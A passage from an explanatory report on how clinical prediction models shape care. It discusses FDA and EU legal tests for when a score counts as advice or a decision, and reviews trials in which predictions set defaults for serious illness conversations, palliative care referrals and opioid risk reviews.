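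These experiments are a better guide to public attitudes than to verdicts. Each participant read a short summary and answered alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides, receive instructions from a judge and have to persuade one another. Participants also knew what the system had recommended and that the patient was harmed, while in a real case the lawyers may argue for months over what the doctor saw and whether a different decision would have helped. Most claims settle or fail before a trial, and in England a judge decides clinical negligence cases without a jury.

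They may still predict how doctors will behave. A doctor who believes that jurors punish doctors for overriding a model will do it less often, whether or not she is right.

### The FDA's test

American and European law each contain a test that bears on whether advice is really advice. The American one determines which software the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates as a medical device. Under a law passed in 2016, software that supports clinicians' decisions is not a device if it meets four criteria. In outline, it must:

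1. not analyse medical images, or signals such as heart tracings
2. work from medical information of the kind that clinicians ordinarily discuss
3. support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing her judgement
4. let her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it.

FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) contains the current interpretation. The FDA recommends that developers meet the fourth criterion by stating in plain language what the software is for, which patients it is meant for, what data it needs, and how they built and tested it. The software should also point out anything unusual about the individual patient's data, such as a missing test result. In one example, software fails the criterion because it suggests follow-up after a mammogram but the doctor can't find out which facts it used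 or which mattered most.

The FDA also counts software for urgent decisions as a device, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. It cites automation bias as part of its reasoning. Examples include sepsis alarms and software that uses hourly oxygen and heart-rate readings to warn that a patient is deteriorating. A tool that predicts future cardiovascular events from facts such as blood pressure and smoking can be exempt from oversight, but one that uses the same inputs to predict an event in the next 24 hours can't.

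The line between them is imprecise. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA moved the limit on urgent decisions from the third criterion to the fourth but still did not define "time critical". Developers have long found the fourth criterion hard to meet. According to FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026), the 2022 guidance seemed to require disclosures that were "virtually impossible" and left developers unsure how to explain a recommendation without revealing trade secrets.

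The test has limited reach in clinical care. Software that fails it becomes subject to the FDA's rules for devices, but is not banned. The guidance is not legally binding. Most importantly, the criterion concerns what the developer intends and discloses, not what happens in a clinic, so software can meet it even if no doctor ever reads the explanation. A birth calculator with a published formula and a few visible inputs could probably meet it, and the criterion would not stop a clinic from refusing labour to every woman who scored below 63%.

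### The SCHUFA ruling

The European test depends on what people do with a score. SCHUFA, a German agency, sells banks a score for how likely someone is to repay a loan. After a bank turned down a person known in the case as OQ, the dispute reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). Article 22 of the EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The court had to decide whether producing the score was itself such a decision, even though the bank made the final choice.

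In *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023), the CJEU ruled that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if a bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract with the person. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the court feared people could get around Article 22 if the score counted only as preparation for the bank's decision. The bank could then say that a person had made the decision, and the agency could say that it had made no decision at all.

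The ruling depends on how the bank used the score. Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the court relied on the German court's description, in which a low score led the bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The same score could therefore be a decision or advice depending on how each lender uses it, and the company that produces the score may not know which it is.

Lawyers expect the reasoning to spread beyond banking, but it is unclear whether it applies to clinical care, because the ruling concerned contracts and the court did not consider treatment. A refusal of treatment could well count as a significant effect. But a hospital often runs a model itself, so there may be no outside company supplying the score. Whether Article 22 applies would then depend on whether the clinician really decides or only confirms the output. The article also has exceptions, including for explicit consent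 and for decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards, and it sets stricter conditions for health data. Where an automated decision rests on consent or a contract, the person can ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the result.

The table shows how both tests would apply to four tools described here if each were used in both places. No court or regulator has made these assessments.

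| Tool and use | FDA's fourth criterion | SCHUFA's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK3, with the doctor free to decide | Probably met, because the decision isn't urgent and the formula is public | Weak case, because many people above the threshold are untreated |
| Sepsis alerts | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Weak case, if staff dismiss most alerts |
| Birth calculator with a 63% cut-off | Possibly met | Strong case, if few women below the cut-off may attempt labour |
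| nH Predict with staff targets | Poor fit, because an insurer uses it to review payment | Depends on how often staff departed from the predicted date |

Doctors who follow a score in "almost all cases" may simply agree with it, so their doing so is an imperfect sign that the score has replaced their judgment. A court would also need to know how long each doctor spent on the decision and whether she had information the model lacked.

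## What happens when a prediction sets the default?

Unlike advice, a default takes effect even if the clinician ignores it. Researchers have tested several defaults in randomised trials, mostly for people who may be near the end of life. Some trials used a prediction model to select patients, and others used simpler criteria.

### How a default works

People tend to keep the option already selected for them. *The joint effect of framing and defaults on choice behavior* gives two well-known examples. More people are organ donors where the law counts everyone as a donor unless they opt out, and employees are 50% more likely to have a pension plan if their employer enrols them automatically.

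There are three common explanations for why people keep defaults. The first is inertia, since people put off a decision and the default takes effect in the meantime. The second is effort, because accepting a default takes no work and declining it takes at least a click. The third is implied endorsement, where people treat the preselected option as a recommendation. For example, a doctor who finds a referral already in the record may assume that a committee of specialists thought it wise.

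Defaults in prescribing software can visibly reduce effort. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record "Nudge" on Opioid Prescribing* describes a new default that made it quicker to prescribe opioids in line with national guidance. Prescribing improved at a site where doctors had often departed from the guidance and changed little at a site where most already followed it, but doctors typed less at both. The study doesn't show how much of the improvement came from less typing, and the trials described below don't separate the three explanations either.

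*Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, a review of 18 hospital studies, found that 19 of 24 changes to record systems improved care without interrupting anyone. Changes to defaults worked most consistently. However, the reviewers judged all but one of the studies to be at moderate or serious risk of bias.

### Why a default is not an alert

An alert and a default can use the same prediction and be equally easy to decline, but they differ in what happens when nobody reads them. Suppose a model flags 100 patients for a specialist consultation, and 70 of them would benefit from it. Doctors read only 40% of the notices, but they make the right decision whenever they read one.

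| Arrangement | Consultations for the 70 who would benefit | Consultations for the 30 who would not |
|---|---|---|
| Alert that suggests a consultation | 28 | 0 |
| Default order that doctors can cancel | 70 | 18 |

The default reaches 42 more patients who would benefit than the alert does, but it leads to 18 unnecessary consultations. If alert fatigue meant that doctors read just 10% of notices, the alert would reach seven of the 70 patients who would benefit. The default would still reach all 70, but it would lead to 27 unnecessary consultations. A default therefore makes the patient's care depend less on the doctor's attention and more on the accuracy of the prediction.

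### Predicted deaths and conversations about serious illness

In a serious illness conversation, a clinician uses a guide to ask what a patient understands about their prognosis and what matters most to them. Most people with cancer die without a record of such a conversation, partly because oncologists recognise fewer than half of the patients who will die within 6 to 12 months.

Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested a way to prompt these conversations at nine cancer clinics in the University of Pennsylvania's health system. Every Thursday, an algorithm used electronic records to estimate the risk of death within 180 days for each patient with an appointment the following week. Each clinician could see a list of up to six of her highest-risk patients, all with a risk of at least 10%.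 On the morning of a listed patient's appointment, she got a text message suggesting a conversation, unless she had ticked a box to stop the text or the patient had recently had a conversation. She also got a weekly email comparing her number of conversations with her colleagues'.

The trial had a stepped-wedge design, in which all clinics start with usual care and switch to the new system in random order. The researchers divided the clinics into eight groups, and two groups switched every four weeks. During usual care, the algorithm still ran but triggered no reminders, so the researchers could compare similar high-risk patients with and without reminders.

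Among high-risk patients, clinicians recorded a conversation for 3.6% of visits under usual care and 15.2% under the new system. The adjusted difference was 11.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.2 to 15.5). The rate also rose by nearly two percentage points among patients the algorithm had not flagged, perhaps because clinicians had become used to thinking about prognosis.

The default in this trial applied only to the reminder text. If a clinician did nothing, the text arrived, but no conversation took place. About 85% of visits by high-risk patients still had no recorded conversation. Manz and colleagues suggest that some clinicians lacked time, some conversations went unrecorded, and the algorithm wrongly flagged some patients.

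They could not separate the effects of the list, the texts and the emails, though they suspected that the default mattered most. Two facts support that suspicion. Clinicians under usual care had already been getting emails that compared them with colleagues, so a comparison alone is unlikely to explain the rise. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer* (Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues, 2024), a later trial of 4,450 high-risk patients, gave every clinician the text reminders and added weekly comparisons for some. Within six months, 11.2% of patients whose clinicians got only reminders had a conversation, compared with 11.5% of those whose clinicians also got comparisons. But because every clinician got reminders, the trial did not test the default itself.

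### Treatment at the end of life

The researchers followed the Pennsylvania clinics for 40 weeks in all, and the effect lasted. *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations* (Manz, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports that by the end of that period, conversation rates among high-risk patients were 13.5% with the system and 3.4% without it.

Among patients who died, 7.5% of those under the new system had chemotherapy or a similar drug treatment in their last 14 days, compared with 10.4% under usual care. Treatment this late rarely helps, and guidelines treat it as a sign of poor care. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.25, a much larger effect than the odds ratio of about 0.7 calculated from the percentages alone. A stepped-wedge trial has to adjust for clinic and calendar time because more of the usual care happens early. But the size of the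 effect here depends heavily on that adjustment, and only 24 patients under usual care had received the late treatment.

The drop was also smaller among the high-risk patients, from 8.3% to 7.2%, and could have been due to chance. If the reminders worked by prompting conversations with those patients, we would expect the clearest drop among them. Hospital deaths, intensive care use and hospice use did not clearly differ. The researchers did not measure patients' distress or quality of life.

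### The patients whom clinicians removed

Clinicians could stop the reminder for any patient on the list. In the main text of their two papers, Manz and colleagues do not report how often clinicians did so, why, or what happened to those patients. The trial shows that a default with an opt-out increased conversations, but not whether clinicians opted out for the right patients.

The missing death rate among the patients whom clinicians removed would help show whether they improved on the algorithm's predictions. Of the 2,261 patients the algorithm flagged as high risk, 35% died during the study. If only 10% of the removed patients had died, the clinicians would probably have had relevant information that the algorithm lacked. If 35% had died, the clinicians would have predicted survival no better than chance. Even then, some removals might have been reasonable, because a clinician may stop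 a reminder for a patient who has already said he doesn't want to discuss dying.

An opt-out also corrects only one kind of error, listing a patient who shouldn't be on the list. Of the 1,417 patients who died, 622 (44%) were not in the high-risk group. Clinicians who talked only to patients on the list would have missed them, so this kind of default needs a way to add patients too.

### Palliative care by default

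Palliative care relieves symptoms and supports people with serious illnesses, often alongside treatment for the illness. Two large trials made referral to palliative care the default. Neither used a clinical prediction model, so they provide evidence about defaults but don't test whether a prediction should set one.

In *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Courtright, Madden and colleagues, 2024), the record system at 11 American hospitals ordered a palliative care consultation for anyone aged 65 or over with advanced lung disease (COPD), dementia or kidney failure. Clinicians could cancel the order. Of the 24,065 patients who stayed at least three days, 43.9% had a consultation under the default, compared with 16.6% under usual care. Consultations also took place about a day earlier under the default.

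The default did not shorten hospital stays, which was the main aim. Penn LDI, a health economics institute, reports stays of 4.9 and 5 days in the two groups. With the default, more patients left hospital with a do-not-resuscitate order or went to a hospice, while deaths in hospital were about as common in both groups. HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain* reports that stays were almost 10% shorter among patients who had a consultation because of the default. That estimate is less certain than the main result, because some patients would have had a consultation anyway and the researchers have to infer which ones.

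Clinicians cancelled fewer than 10% of the default orders for palliative care consultations, according to the National Institute on Aging, which helped to fund the trial. But more than half of the patients under the default had no consultation, so cancellations can't explain most of the missing consultations. HealthDay mentions staffing as a possible reason, and the hospitals had not hired more palliative care staff to carry out the orders.

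A more recent trial, *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), studied 562 people with advanced lung or digestive cancers at 15 clinics in Tennessee. A computer gave each patient points for risk factors taken from a guideline. This score did not estimate the probability of any outcome, and nobody had validated it on other patients. Research staff checked the records of the patients selected by this score and removed those with inaccurate scores. Clinicians at seven of the clinics then got a message explaining why each patient qualified. If a clinician did not opt out within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered a visit.

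Clinicians opted out for 31 of 296 patients (10.5%). The most common reasons were that the patient's symptoms were too mild (12 patients), that attending would be hard for the patient (seven) and that it was too early (seven). Of the remaining 265 patients, 166 accepted a visit. Within 12 weeks, 43.9% of patients at these clinics had seen a palliative care specialist, compared with 8.3% at the other clinics. Late drug treatment was less common among those who died (6.5% compared with 16.1%), but these percentages represent only 20 patients. Quality of life did not improve, though about half of the patients who answered the first survey did not answer at 24 weeks.

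| Trial | How it selected patients | If the clinician did nothing | Result, usual care and default | Clinicians' refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manz and colleagues | Predicted risk of death | She got a text reminder | Conversations at 3.6% and 15.2% of high-risk visits | Not in the main reports |
| Courtright and colleagues | Age and diagnosis | The order for a consultation stood | Consultations for 16.6% and 43.9% of patients | Under 10% of orders |
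| Parikh and colleagues | Points for guideline risk factors | A nurse phoned the patient | Visits for 8.3% and 43.9% of patients | 10.5% of patients |

The increases were larger where the default left less for the clinician to do. A clinician who got a text still had to start a difficult conversation herself, whereas in the other two trials someone else took the next step. The trials differed in too many other ways to show that this caused the larger increases.

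### A score that requires a review

The Veterans Health Administration (VHA), which runs hospitals for American military veterans, used a prediction to make clinicians look at a case without telling them what to do. Its Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) covers patients with opioid prescriptions. As *Protocol for evaluating the nationwide implementation of the VA Stratification Tool* explains, every day STORM calculates each patient's risk of events such as an overdose and displays it beside a list of recommended precautions.

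In March 2018, the VHA told its medical centres to review every patient in the top 1% of scores. A team from several specialties had to consider the patient's risks, prescriptions and precautions, but could then continue, change or stop the opioid. On paper, this made the score binding for the review but only advisory for treatment.

The VHA later extended the requirement to the top 5%, and randomly chose which of its 140 centres would do so in February 2019 and which in August. This lowered the cut-off from a predicted one-year risk of about 17% to about 6%. Among the 44,042 patients whose scores were between the two cut-offs, researchers then compared those whose centre had already extended the requirement with those whose centre had not.

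| Outcome within about four months | Review not required | Review required |
|---|---|---|
| Case review | 4.2% | 29.8% |
| Any recorded serious event, such as an overdose or a fall | 12.2% | 12.2% |
| Death | 6.7% | 6.9% |

Most patients had no recorded review even when the policy required one, so the rule was far from binding in practice. The trial's main outcome, serious events, did not change. Death rates were also similar, but after the researchers adjusted for calendar time, medical centre and patients' characteristics, the odds of death were 22% lower where reviews were required (odds ratio 0.78, 95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.94).

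### Competing explanations for the STORM result

The reviews may have saved lives. Patients in the review group received slightly more of the recommended precautions, such as a kit with naloxone, a drug that reverses an overdose. Recorded serious events did not change, but closer contact with doctors could prevent some events and lead to more of the others being recorded, which could hide a benefit.

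But the size of the effect is hard to explain through the reviews alone. With a death rate of 6.7%, a 22% reduction in the odds would prevent about 1.4 deaths per 100 patients. Only about 26 more patients per 100 had a review. If those patients were typical of the group, the reviews would have had to prevent about four in five of their deaths to account for the whole reduction. Perhaps the "very high risk" label changed the care of patients who had no formal review. The effect could also be due to chance, since the researchers added death as an exploratory outcome after the trial had begun.

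A second analysis of the same trial, by contrast, found that among 28,251 patients with a new diagnosis of opioid use disorder (addiction to opioids), the odds of death within 90 days were 74% higher at centres that had extended the requirement. The increase was much larger among patients who had an opioid prescription before the diagnosis but not after it. The physician Darius Rastegar suggests that doctors may have stopped or reduced opioids too quickly, with too little support for newly diagnosed patients.

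That explanation is plausible, because people who suddenly lose a prescription may turn to more dangerous drugs, but it is unproven, since the VHA did not randomly assign anyone to lose a prescription. The reviews may also have changed which patients received the diagnosis, which would mean the two groups were not fully comparable. Neither analysis shows whether STORM reduced deaths overall, but together they are a reason to check what clinicians do for different patients after a required review.

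To test whether pressure helped, the VHA also warned half of its centres that they would face extra oversight and support if they completed fewer than 97% of their reviews, according to *Proceedings from the 12th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*. Minegishi, Garrido and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Policy Evaluation of the Veterans Health Administration Stratification Tool*, found no link between the warning and serious events or deaths. Patients at the centres without the warning were more likely to get a review.

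### Conditions for a defensible default

A prediction can be good enough to set one default but far too weak to set another. About two-thirds of the patients whom the Pennsylvania algorithm flagged were still alive when the study ended. That error rate may be acceptable for a reminder, because an early conversation takes some time and perhaps causes some distress, while a patient who dies without one has lost the chance. In Takvorian and colleagues' trial, 88% of the patients who answered a questionnaire wanted to know "all the details" from their care team. Cancelling chemotherapy by default for the same flagged patients would cancel it for nearly two survivors for every patient who died.

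All of these trials tested defaults that added a reminder, a consultation or a review. None tested a default that withdrew care, so applying their results to withdrawals is a guess. Suppose 100 patients in a nursing home reach their predicted discharge date, 50 of them still need care, and staff have time to assess only 40% of cases. If care continues by default, 30 patients stay longer than necessary but nobody loses care they need, whereas if it stops by default, 30 patients lose care they need. A default can also add one thing and lead to the withdrawal of another, as in STORM, where a review adds a meeting but may end with a doctor stopping a drug.

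No trial varied how hard it was to decline, so the case for an easy opt-out is based on reasoning alone. Clinicians who rarely decline a default may not have read the messages. In Parikh and colleagues' trial, a doctor who was away for 48 hours would have agreed to every referral by default. Patients provided a second check, and about three times as many referrals ended because the patient did not agree as because the clinician opted out. This check is missing when the patient is unconscious or the insurer has stopped paying.

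An alternative to a default is to make the clinician choose. *A Pragmatic Trial of an Active Choice Nudge* (2023) is the registration of a trial that prompts clinicians at six Pennsylvania hospitals either to provide palliative care themselves or to call in specialists for inpatients at high risk of dying within six months. With a forced choice, a clinician's failure to respond doesn't count as agreement, but choosing takes more of the clinician's time than a default does.

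Hospitals should record refusals as they would any other override, and the Tennessee trial shows how the reasons could be useful. If clinicians often wrote "too early", the hospital could check whether those patients needed palliative care within the next few months, and raise the threshold if they did not. If patients had trouble attending, it could offer video visits. But the trial's 31 refusals are too few to reveal such patterns, and Parikh and colleagues did not report how those patients fared. Asking for a reason may also discourage clinicians from refusing. The trial can't show how much, because every clinician who could opt out was also asked for a reason.
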